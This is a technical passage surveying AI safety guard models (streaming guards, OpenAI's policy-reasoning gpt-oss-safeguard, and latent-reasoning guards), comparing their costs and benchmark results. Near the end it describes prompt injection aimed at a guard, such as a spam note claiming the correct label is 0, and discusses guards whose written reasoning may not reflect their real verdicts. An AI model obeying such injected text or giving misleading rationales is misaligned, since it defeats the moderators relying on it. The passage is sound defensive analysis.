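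Qwen3Guard-Stream processes 1,024 tokens, 16.5 times fewer than repeated checks would. With n checks the ratio is (n + 1) / 2, so it roughly doubles, to 32.5, for a response twice as long. The Qwen Team's timings follow the same pattern. Qwen3Guard-Stream's time grows almost linearly with response length, while the time for repeated checks grows much faster.

But the comparison overstates the computation that repeated checks require. Qwen3Guard-Gen is also a decoder, so its intermediate results for the first 992 tokens remain valid when another 32 arrive. Software can store these results and process only the new tokens, a technique called prefix caching. Qwen3Guard-Gen then processes 1,024 response tokens in total, the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream.

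Qwen3Guard-Gen still does some extra work. Its template places roughly 100 tokens of instructions after the conversation, and the guard has to reprocess them at every check because the text before them has changed. It must also generate a verdict of about 12 tokens each time. The total becomes 32 × (32 + 100 + 12), or 4,608 tokens, which reduces the gap from 16.5 times to 4.5 times.

Even this may overstate the advantage of streaming, since the number of sequential passes through the model also matters. If the operator sends Qwen3Guard-Stream one token at a time, the guard needs 1,024 passes, and the hardware must fetch all the weights for each one. Repeated checks with caching need about 384 passes, 12 for each verdict, or fewer if the software stops after the safety label, which comes first. Qwen's example for SGLang, a program for serving language models, sends the guard eight tokens at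 a time, which cuts the number of passes to 128 but delays a flag by up to seven tokens.

The Qwen Team did not time repeated checks with caching, so the difference in speed is unknown. One-token passes are at least fast enough for live use. Kavumba and colleagues measured between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the streaming guards they tested, which was always less than the time Llama 3 8B took to generate a token on the same setup.

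### Chat models with a different tokenizer

Qwen3Guard-Stream takes token IDs from Qwen3's vocabulary as input, so a chat model with the same tokenizer can pass its tokens on directly. For any other chat model, according to Qwen, the operator must convert the output to text, split it into Qwen3 tokens and send them to the guard in order. The guard therefore also works with chat models that companies offer only as an online service.

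The conversion is harder when the two models split a word differently. A chat model might write "bomb" and then "ing", while the guard's vocabulary might have a single token for "bombing". Software that has already sent "bomb" to the guard would then have to retract it. The simplest solution is to hold back the last word until the next one begins, which adds a short delay.

### SentGuard: checking by sentence

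Three groups of researchers have since proposed streaming guards that don't use token labels like Qwen's. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that guards shouldn't judge individual tokens at all, because a single token carries too little meaning, which makes decisions unstable, increases false alarms and forces the guard to run too often.

SentGuard, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, checks the response after each sentence. A buffer holds back the newest sentence while SentGuard judges the response so far, so the user sees only sentences that have passed. The chat model writes the next sentence during the check.

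A check takes 36 milliseconds on average. The test responses had 16 chunks, or "sentences", of about 10 tokens each. At 160 tokens per second, the chat model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk, so each check finishes while the next chunk is being written. In a simulation, only the final check added to the total time. If the chat model had paused for every check, the delay would have been 16 × 36, or 576 milliseconds. The user also waits for the first chunk to be written and checked, which takes about 0.3 seconds at 40 tokens per second.

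To train the guard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of 62,000 complete and partial conversations with labels for the text up to a given sentence. On WildGuardTest, a version trained only on complete responses caught 61.3% of harmful responses within two sentences, while the final version, also trained on partial responses, caught 88.7%.

The table gives averages over all five test sets and over the four other than StreamSafe. A false alarm is a flag at any point in a harmless response.

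| Guard | Caught within two sentences, five sets | False alarms, five sets | Caught within two sentences, without StreamSafe | False alarms, without StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 77.9% | 18.5% | 84.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 69.6% | 9.3% | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| SentGuard 4B | 90.5% | 7.4% | 90.7% | 8.1% |

SentGuard clearly reacts sooner, even on data from other developers. But the results don't support the claim that judging token by token causes more false alarms. When StreamSafe is excluded, the two streaming guards have almost the same false-alarm rate, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's is lower on XSTest and WildGuardTest. The criticism is also incomplete, because Qwen3Guard-Stream uses all the preceding text when it labels a token, and an operator can send it several tokens at a time.

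Repeated checks with Qwen3Guard-Gen also raise twice as many false alarms over the five sets as Qwen3Guard-Stream does, although they catch more harm early. Caching would reduce the computation these checks need, but not the number of false alarms.

### StreamGuard: forecasting where a response is heading

Kavumba and colleagues accept decisions at every token but object to labels that mark an exact boundary. Such labels are expensive, depend on the models that produce and judge the continuations, and refer to positions in one tokenizer. Their guard, StreamGuard, instead estimates how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be.

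Four language models each continue a prefix four times, and the 8B version of Qwen3Guard scores the 16 completed responses between 0 and 1. The training target for the prefix is the average:

target = (score_1 + … + score_16) / 16

If 12 of 16 completions score 1 and the rest score 0, StreamGuard's target is 0.75. At the last token, the target is the label of the whole response. The Qwen Team generates similar continuations but converts them to a yes-or-no label using an 85% threshold, then has a second model reject prefixes that are not yet harmful. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". Qwen3Guard-Stream may still classify this as safe because it contains no instructions yet, while StreamGuard learns to give it a high score.

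| Measure | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | StreamGuard 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1, prompts | 86.7 | 88.2 |
| Average F1, responses | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Flagged by the end of the marked sentence | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Never flagged | 7.9% | 4.9% |

These gains are modest and may not come from forecasting, because StreamGuard trained on examples from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and BeaverTails, whose test sets count toward the averages. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless responses in XSTest, compared with about 5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, so it didn't gain recall simply by flagging more responses.

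The better-supported advantage is that the targets are attached to pieces of text, so they work with any tokenizer. Kavumba and colleagues reused them to train a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, which averaged an F1 of 81.3% on responses and missed only 3.5% of the 813 harmful ones.

Generating continuations for forecasting still costs money, and the results depend on which models write them. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the harmful responses in time with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, but only 85.9% with continuations from Qwen2.5 7B alone. A forecast based on other models can also be wrong about the chat model in use, which might have turned the bomb sentence into a refusal. Targets for the first token and every eighth one after that worked about as well as a denser set, so using fewer targets can save money.

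### NExT-Guard: streaming without token labels

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) want to eliminate token labels. They argue that these labels are expensive and subjective, because the harm in a word often depends on distant context, and that developers must redo them whenever the policy changes. They also argue that guards trained on token labels learn to react to isolated keywords.

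Their alternative starts from a guard for complete responses, Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, and reads its hidden states while it processes the text. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. To find those related to harm, the researchers record each feature's highest value in every text of a labelled sample, then compute

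s = (mean in unsafe texts − mean in safe texts) / (standard deviation in unsafe texts + standard deviation in safe texts)

A feature with a high s is consistently more active in unsafe texts. NExT-Guard keeps the 32 best features, multiplies each one's value at the current token by its s, and adds the products to get the token's risk score. Generation stops when the score exceeds a threshold. This method requires labels only for whole texts, not for individual tokens.

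Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because it can use autoencoders already published for the underlying language model, but they report training one on Qwen3Guard-Gen for their main experiments. An operator whose guard has no suitable published autoencoder would also have to train one.

To test whether the guards were reacting to keywords, Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to intervene before that token, while NExT-Guard's interventions were distributed much like the human marks. The retest on the 813 responses also implied that Qwen3Guard-Stream flags early, although Fang and colleagues chose responses for this test in which the harm was easy to locate.

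Their accuracy claims are weaker. They report an average F1 of 90.8% on three sets of prompts, 6.4 points above the best other streaming guard. But the scores they give for Qwen3Guard-Stream closely match its loose-mode scores. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives strict-mode averages of 90.7% for the 4B model and 90.3% for the 8B model on the same sets, so the lead almost disappears.

Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard averages 84.3% on responses, compared with 77.0% for the best other streaming guard. Nearly all of that lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scores 88.8% and the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 63.7%. On BeaverTails, NExT-Guard scores lower than the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream. The SafeRLHF result is hard to interpret because scores on this dataset vary widely between papers. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, for example, scores 70.5% in the Qwen Team's tests and 93.2% in Yu and colleagues'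 tests. The papers probably use different portions or labels of the dataset, and such a mismatch could account for most of NExT-Guard's lead.

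## gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning over a policy supplied by the operator

To change a rule in most of the guards described so far, operators must collect new labels and retrain the model. Llama Guard is a partial exception, but it works well only with policies close to Meta's. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning guard for policies that operators write. It takes the policy and the content as input, reasons through the rules in text, and outputs a label.

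OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the usual way of building a classifier. People label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the rules from what the flagged examples have in common, without seeing the policy. When a rule changes, some of the old labels become wrong, so the developer has to correct them and retrain. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator edits the prompt and the new rule applies from the next item on. The rules don't have to concern safety. OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews.

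### Sizes, reasoning effort and training

OpenAI fine-tuned the guard from gpt-oss, its open-weight general reasoning models, which use a mixture-of-experts design. The larger version, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, and fits on a single H100 data-centre GPU, according to OpenAI's model card. The smaller version, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, has 21 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active.

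At two operations per active parameter, the 20b model needs about 7 billion operations per token and the 120b model about 10 billion, compared with 16 billion for an ordinary guard with 8 billion parameters. The reasoning models are still slower because they write out their reasoning before the label. They also need memory for all their parameters, including the inactive ones.

The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium (the default) or high. OpenAI wrote the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* with ROOST, an organisation that develops open-source tools for online safety. The guide recommends low effort for simple decisions and higher effort for policies whose rules interact. The operator puts the policy in the system message and the content to be classified in the user message. The model outputs its reasoning and its label in separate channels, so the operator's software can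 act on the label and store the reasoning for later review.

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight version of an approach that OpenAI developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement fine-tuning. The model received a labelling task under a policy and earned a reward when its judgement matched that of a human expert. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or examples, or specify whether gpt-oss-safeguard had the same training.

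OpenAI can change Safety Reasoner's policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new product under a strict policy, then relaxes the rules as it learns which risks occur in practice. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total compute. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos as OpenAI's models generate them, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text.

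### An example: one clause in a policy on spoilers

A hypothetical policy for a forum about a television series has the four parts that OpenAI recommends: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and borderline examples.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Return 1 and the rule's code if the post breaks the policy. Otherwise return 0. |
| Definitions | A "major event" is a death, a wedding, a betrayal or the solution to a mystery. |
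| Violation (1) | V1: a post that states or hints at a major event in the newest episode. |
| No violation (0) | A1: any post that begins with the word SPOILER. A2: a guess by someone who has not seen the episode. |
| Examples | "So the gardener did it after all." → 1, V1. "I bet the gardener did it. Can't wait for tonight!" → 0. |

A member writes: "Just watched the new episode. No details, but if the captain is your favourite, have tissues ready." The guard's reasoning could go as follows:

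1. The post doesn't begin with SPOILER, so A1 does not apply.
2. The writer has seen the episode, so this is not a guess and A2 does not apply.
3. The post names no event, but it tells readers to expect tears over the captain. That suggests a death or perhaps a wedding, and both are major events.
4. V1 covers hints, so the label is 1, with the code V1.

If the moderators decide that this is too strict, they can change "states or hints at" to "states". The first three steps give the same results. In the fourth, V1 no longer covers the post, because the post only hints at an event, and the label becomes 0. With a trained classifier, the forum would have to find the labelled posts that only hint at events, relabel them and retrain the classifier. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard have no category for spoilers.

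The wording also matters. If V1 had used the phrase "reveals a major event", it would have been unclear whether a hint counts. OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", specify which rule wins in a conflict, send unclear cases to a person, and include four to six short examples. One of OpenAI's own policies, on dangerous activities for teenagers, includes examples showing that a user may ask where to buy an allergy medicine, but not where to buy it for an online overdose challenge.

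Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model gives reasonable results with about 10,000. OpenAI also claims that the model reasons more carefully when the operator asks for a short rationale with the label. It publishes no measurements to support the policy lengths or this claim. In the guide's sample format, the rationale comes after the label, so any benefit would have to come from the reasoning the model does before it writes the label.

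The same sample includes a "confidence" field, in which the model writes a word such as "high". Because this is not a probability like the scores of other guards, an operator can't adjust a threshold in small steps. The main way to make gpt-oss-safeguard stricter or more lenient is to edit the policy.

### Why a score of 46% can be the better result

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports OpenAI's tests of the models. In the main test, the models received several of OpenAI's policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if its labels under all of them were right. The table also gives F1 scores on two public test sets. All figures are percentages. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking was a much larger general model that the company offered at the time.

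| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

A score below 50% would be terrible for a single yes-or-no question, but small errors add up quickly when every answer has to be right. If a model is right about each policy with probability a, and its errors are independent, the probability that it is right about all n policies is

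multi-policy accuracy = aⁿ

If errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy on each of 15 policies would get all 15 right 46.3% of the time, which matches gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used. With ten policies, that score would correspond to 92.6% accuracy per policy, and the plain gpt-oss-120b's score to 89.4%, so a difference of about three points per policy could produce the 14-point gap in the table.

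The true accuracy per policy is probably lower than this calculation implies, because errors tend to cluster on the same difficult texts. Accuracy also overstates how well a guard performs when most texts break few of the policies, since a guard that always answered "no violation" would usually be right. OpenAI reports neither recall nor the false positive rate for this test.

The comparison between models is still informative because all were tested on the same items. Fine-tuning raised the score by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. The 20b model's lead of 0.4 points over gpt-5-thinking is too small to mean much. The test may also favour OpenAI's guards over other models if those guards were trained on similar policies, which OpenAI does not discuss.

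The score's meaning for an operator with several policies depends on what happens after a violation. If the server blocks a post that breaks any policy, the guard doesn't need to identify the right one, and 46.3% understates the guard's usefulness. But if one policy leads to a warning and another to a police report, each label matters, and more than half the items in a test like this would get at least one wrong label.

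OpenAI also found that adding policies to the prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". Running the guard once for each policy would avoid this, but the model would have to read the content and write its reasoning again each time. Even then, the chance that every label is right would fall as the number of policies grows.

On the public test sets, fine-tuning adds 2.5 to 4.2 points, and the larger model does no better than the smaller one, so the 20b model looks like the sensible first choice for a simple policy. OpenAI labelled the OpenAI Moderation set itself and used its own internal policies for it, so the policies should fit the labels unusually well. In loose mode, the 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen does about as well on both sets while generating only a few tokens, but it scores far lower in strict mode.

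### Policies whose rules interact

Real policies contain exceptions and conditions. The television forum might allow hints in a thread for people who have seen the episode, but require a warning there if the episode has not yet aired abroad. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle such rules. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three versions of a policy. The first version has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The third has about 33 rules and expresses them through invented concepts, which the model has to learn from the policy itself.

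The model must name every rule that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven, and no others. In one form of the test, it reads the whole policy at once. In the other, it judges one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, and the researchers combine the answers. The table gives the percentage of conversations with a completely correct answer. GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, had the best overall result when given the whole policy.

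| Model | Method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
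| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |

The guards do roughly as well with independent rules as in OpenAI's multi-policy test, but they almost never get a whole policy right when the rules have exceptions and conditions. The strict scoring explains only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues also counted errors rule by rule, as a share of all the rules that were either broken or flagged. For the 120b model, that share rose from 18.0% with independent rules to 52.3% with exceptions and conditions.

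Judging one rule at a time raises the 120b model's score on interacting rules from 2.0% to 42.3%. So the model can usually apply an exception that sits beside the rule it modifies, but has trouble finding and combining the relevant rules in a long policy. An operator could help by writing each exception directly under its rule and splitting a long policy into independent parts. Running the guard separately for all 29 rules would be too expensive for most services.

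Two features of the benchmark make the scores look lower than they might be in practice. The inputs average 1,600 to 4,300 tokens, including the conversation, so many of the policies are probably longer than the 400 to 600 tokens OpenAI recommends. Language models also produced the labels by majority vote, and experts checked only a sample. If 1% of those labels were wrong, about 28% of the 33-rule policies would have at least one wrong label, and even a perfect guard would fail on them. Neither problem explains why GPT-5.5 handles exceptions so much better in the same test.

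Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting tested to the highest barely changed its results on independent rules but clearly improved them on the harder policies. If gpt-oss-safeguard behaves the same way, low effort should be enough for a short list of independent rules.

Other tests in 2026 suggest that the advantage over guards with fixed categories depends on how unusual the policy is. In *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing professional work, the 20b model was given a policy written for the task and beat the 8B Qwen3Guard-Gen by a large margin at recognising unsafe instructions. The general models behind the agents did much better still when used as judges.

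*BELLS-O* (2026) covers more familiar harms, where Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode caught more harmful responses than the 20b model in ten of eleven categories, including hate speech (85.0% against 71.2%). These rates don't count false alarms, which strict mode makes more likely, so they don't show which guard is better. But they give little reason to use a reasoning model when a standard taxonomy fits the operator's needs.

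### Whether the written reasoning explains the verdict

gpt-oss-safeguard could write a plausible justification, such as "V1 covers hints", for a label it reached in some other way. A moderator who reads that justification will naturally assume that the cited rule caused the verdict. No published test appears to establish how often this assumption is wrong.

According to its technical report, OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the content of the written reasoning. The usual argument for this choice is that a model penalised for reasoning that looks wrong may learn to write reasoning that looks right without changing how it reaches its answers. The drawback is that training doesn't directly reward accurate reasoning either. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinations, including statements that don't reflect the policy in the input.

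A reasoning guard's label can contradict its written reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different guard, fine-tuned to write out its reasoning, sometimes identified a harm and then labelled the text safe, and sometimes labelled text unsafe after reasoning that supported allowing it. Software that reads only the label would miss these contradictions. A second model could compare the reasoning with the label, but a match would not prove that one caused the other.

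Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether a model's verdicts depend on the policy's rules. They took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct label became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, gave the right label in 82% of cases when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard trained to follow written policies, did so in only 36%, although the two models had nearly the same F1 with the full policy.

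Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdict. Qwen3-4B kept the same verdict 79.6% of the time without reasoning and 89.1% with it. Reasoning therefore seems to make verdicts depend more closely on the policy. But in the first test, the reasoning model still flagged 18% of the items after the rule against them was removed, perhaps because it had learned to treat such content as harmful under any policy.

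Neither experiment included gpt-oss-safeguard, but an operator can run the same checks on it. If the guard flags the post about the captain and cites V1, deleting V1 should change the label to 0. If the label stays at 1, V1 was not the real reason, or at least not the only one. This check requires a second run of the model, so it suits audits and appeals better than live traffic.

### Limits

One of the two main limitations OpenAI states is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. A likely reason is that the labels record how experts settled thousands of borderline cases, which is more than a policy of a few hundred words can cover. An operator with a stable policy and plenty of labels may therefore be better off training a classifier. Writing a policy makes more sense when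 a harm is new, examples are scarce, or the rules change often.

The second limitation is that reasoning takes time and compute, so running the model on everything a large platform publishes would be difficult. OpenAI first runs small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner checks. In some cases it also runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on, and intervenes if the model finds a violation.

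A third weakness, which OpenAI does not list with the other two, is prompt injection aimed at the guard itself. An attacker might, for example, add a note to a spam message saying that the correct answer is 0. OpenAI's technical report includes a similar test, in which a user tries to make the model write "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The 120b safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the 20b in 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the plain gpt-oss models of the same sizes.

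OpenAI considers this less important for gpt-oss-safeguard because end users should not be chatting with it. But the text to be classified goes into the user message, and on a public platform anyone can write that text. The experiment used a chat setting, so success rates against a moderation policy could be quite different. An operator should test the guard against such attacks before relying on it to block content automatically.

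### Experience since the release

ROOST runs a community in which safety teams exchange policies and test results for open models. In December 2025 it held a hackathon in San Francisco with OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts the model's weights. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, reports that 75 people took part and worked on a wide range of projects. One team built an assistant for reviewing users' appeals. Another gave the model controversial statements without a policy to see which ones it approved of by default. A third tested non-English policies and prompts for humanitarian aid.

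Little is known about how well the models apply policies in different languages. OpenAI tested them in 14 languages, but on a general knowledge exam rather than on moderation. At high reasoning effort, the 20b model scored 80.2% in German and 52.6% in Yoruba, so it may also apply policies less reliably in languages that are rare in its training data.

Chang and colleagues report that the model had over 40,000 downloads a month by the time of the hackathon. They caution that even high-performing models like this one are "not perfect solutions for every context". Their account celebrates the event and gives no accuracy figures, so it is better evidence of interest in the model than of how well it performs.

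Writing a good policy has proved difficult. OpenAI says that precisely defining risks to teenagers is one of the biggest challenges for developers, and it has released ready-made policies to help. They cover six subjects, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods. An operator can put them in the prompt and edit them, which is easier than writing a policy from scratch.

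In a small trial that an engineer reported on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's project tracker, the 20b model used 14.3 GiB of memory on an AMD data-centre GPU. It took about one second to answer requests of roughly 200 tokens with about 100 tokens of output. At that speed, 300 tokens of reasoning would take about three seconds, which is acceptable for a queue of reported edits but slow for a check that must finish before a chat model can reply.

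OpenAI does not appear to have released a newer version. In August 2026, its model card still listed the two original sizes and did not mention a successor.

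## GuardReasoner and its successors: making reasoning guards faster

gpt-oss-safeguard reasons because an operator can give it a new policy at any time. GuardReasoner, which appeared nine months earlier, reasons about a task that stays the same. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write out their reasoning and then output three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. The researchers wanted a guard that was more accurate and whose verdicts people could understand. But the reasoning also lengthens the 8B model's output from about 17 tokens to 260. In 2026, several groups looked for ways to keep the accuracy without writing the reasoning every time.

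### How GuardReasoner learned to reason

Liu, Gao and colleagues started with the training sets of WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, which contain labels but no reasons for them. They gave GPT-4o each prompt and response with the correct labels and asked it to write small reasoning steps that led to those labels. This produced 127,544 examples with an average of 3.6 steps each. Because GPT-4o already had the labels, its steps are justifications of a given answer, and GuardReasoner learned to write such justifications.

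Training had two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of loss as Llama Guard's, here covering the reasoning as well as the labels. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. To find pairs, the researchers had the model answer each training example several times with some randomness. They kept only examples that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct output with an incorrect one. Three more models, trained on different parts of the data, supplied further pairs. The loss for a pair is

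loss = −α × log σ(A − B)

where σ is the sigmoid function. A is a constant times the logarithm of p_new / p_old for the correct output, and B is the same for the incorrect output. Here p_old is the output's probability before this stage and p_new its probability now. The loss therefore falls as the correct output becomes more likely and the incorrect one less likely. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples that the model got wrong more often.

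### How much the reasoning adds

The 8B model has an average F1 of 84.1% over the three tasks, 20.8 points above Llama Guard 3. This lead is inflated because a third of the average comes from detecting refusals, which Llama Guard 3 was not designed to do. The lead is 12.6 points for detecting harmful prompts and 16.3 for harmful responses. GuardReasoner was also trained on data from the same collections as several of the test sets, which gave it an advantage.

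An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, compares training with and without the reasoning. The figures are average F1 scores in percent.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard data | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning and labels, first stage | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Reasoning and labels, both stages | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

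With all four datasets, adding reasoning raises F1 by 6.3 points for the smallest model and 15.9 points for the largest. The second stage adds at most one point.

The label-only models look badly trained, though. When trained on all four datasets, the 8B model does worse than the 1B model, and worse than it did when trained on the WildGuard data alone. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard that outputs only labels, averages 82.0% in the same paper. GuardReasoner beats it by only about two points, which is probably closer to the benefit of reasoning.

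### CoLaGuard: reasoning in hidden states

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its last hidden state back into itself as the next input instead of picking a token after each pass. Each step is still a full pass through the model, but a few steps replace hundreds of written tokens.

Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, built a guard called CoLaGuard in this way. It judges a prompt and response as follows:

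1. The guard reads the instruction, the prompt and the response, which produces a hidden state h.
2. It computes the probabilities of the next token from h but writes nothing. Instead, it averages the embeddings of the likeliest tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
3. It mixes this average with h, and in the 8B version a small network adjusts the result.
4. The mixture becomes the input for the next pass.
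5. After six such steps, the guard returns to ordinary text and writes the two labels, one for the prompt and one for the response.

The mixture in step 3 is

input = 0.6 × h + 0.4 × Σ_v p(v) × e(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and e(v) its embedding. If the likeliest next words were "weapon" at 60% and "violence" at 40%, a written rationale would have to commit to one of them, while the average keeps some of both. The average also makes the input look more like the token embeddings that the model learned to process. A version that fed back h alone had an F1 of 81.8%, two points lower.

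Written rationales appear only in training. Sai and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GuardReasoner's data to write its reasoning in full. They then replaced the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time. The table shows what comes between the input and the labels for an example with three written steps.

| Training stage | Reasoning before the labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | Written steps 1, 2 and 3 |
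| 1 | One hidden step, then written steps 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Two hidden steps, then written step 3 |
| 3 | Three hidden steps |
| 6 | Six hidden steps |

The loss covers only the remaining written text and the labels, so the hidden states have no direct training target. In stage 1, this encourages the hidden step to carry the information from step 1 that helps the model predict steps 2 and 3 and the labels. Earlier work found that replacing too much text at once makes training unstable. About 80% of the examples have at most six written steps, and a final stage removes any text left in the longer ones.

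### REALGuard and LR-Guard: fewer steps in sequence

CoLaGuard always takes six hidden steps, whereas REALGuard (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *REALGUARD*) decides after each step whether to continue. It stops when the probability of an end-of-reasoning marker exceeds 0.7, or after six steps. The 8B version takes 1.6 steps on average. The researchers started from trained GuardReasoner models and replaced the written reasoning for one task at a time, beginning with harmful prompts and ending with harmful responses.

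*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard. Its teacher, a guard called ARBITER, writes the strongest harmless reading of a prompt, then the strongest harmful reading, and then a comparison of the two. LR-Guard replaces these texts with 32 special tokens at the end of its input, eight for each reading and sixteen for the comparison. Since all 32 are known in advance, the model processes them in parallel during prefill and needs no sequential hidden steps.

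To make these tokens replace the texts, Islam and colleagues summarised the teacher's hidden states for each text as a vector h, and LR-Guard's states at the matching tokens as a vector z. They trained LR-Guard to minimise 1 − cos(h, z), which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. They also trained it on the correct labels, and on the teacher's label probabilities where the teacher was right.

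The table compares each guard with the reasoning guard it was meant to speed up. F1 scores are in percent.

| Guard | Baseline | F1, baseline → guard | Time per input, baseline → guard | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard 8B | GuardReasoner 8B | 83.8 → 83.8 | 4,408 → 342 ms | 12.9× |
| REALGuard 1B | GuardReasoner 1B | 81.7 → 82.9 | 425 → 27 ms | 15.7× |
| REALGuard 3B | GuardReasoner 3B | 82.5 → 84.3 | 622 → 49 ms | 12.6× |
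| REALGuard 8B | GuardReasoner 8B | 84.0 → 84.9 | 792 → 57 ms | 13.9× |
| LR-Guard 8B, one prompt at a time | ARBITER | 89.1 → 88.9 | 9,360 → 70 ms | 133× |
| LR-Guard 8B, 50 prompts at once | ARBITER | 89.1 → 88.9 | 558 → 25 ms | 22.6× |

The F1 scores are comparable only within a row. CoLaGuard's average covers prompts and responses, and REALGuard's also covers refusals. LR-Guard's figure covers only the prompts in one test set, which comes from the same collection as its training data. When Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard on ToxicChat instead, its F1 on the same test prompts fell to 73.8%.

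LR-Guard is 133 times faster than ARBITER when the operator needs only a one-word decision. Its full output repeats the label and lists the phrases that make the prompt unsafe, which takes 505 ms for a single prompt and reduces the speed-up to 19.4 times. The speed-up also shrinks when 50 prompts are processed together, because the prompts share each fetch of the model's weights and ARBITER's long outputs benefit much more from this.

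The times depend heavily on how researchers measure them. GuardReasoner 8B takes 4,408 ms per input in one row and 792 ms in another, and its own paper reports 36 ms. Generating 260 tokens in 36 ms would mean 0.14 ms per token, far too fast for a model this size, so that figure must be an average over many inputs processed together. REALGuard's times come from batches of eight and look like the batch's time divided by eight. If so, the 8B model takes almost half a second per batch, and users wait that long for a verdict. The speed-ups are more reliable than the times because each paper measured both guards the same way.

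### What the hidden steps contribute

These guards could be accurate because they reason in hidden states, or simply because they were trained on rationales. Sai and colleagues tested this by cutting CoLaGuard's hidden reasoning short. Its F1 was 80.9% with no steps, 82.3% with two and 83.8% with all six. Llama Guard 3 scored 75.6%, so CoLaGuard keeps more than half of its lead without hidden reasoning. (The paper puts two of Llama Guard 3's scores in the wrong columns. Correcting them lowers its average to about 73.5%, which widens the lead.) The 2.9-point gain from using all six steps may overstate the value of hidden reasoning, because CoLaGuard was trained with six steps and might have scored higher without them if it had been trained that way.

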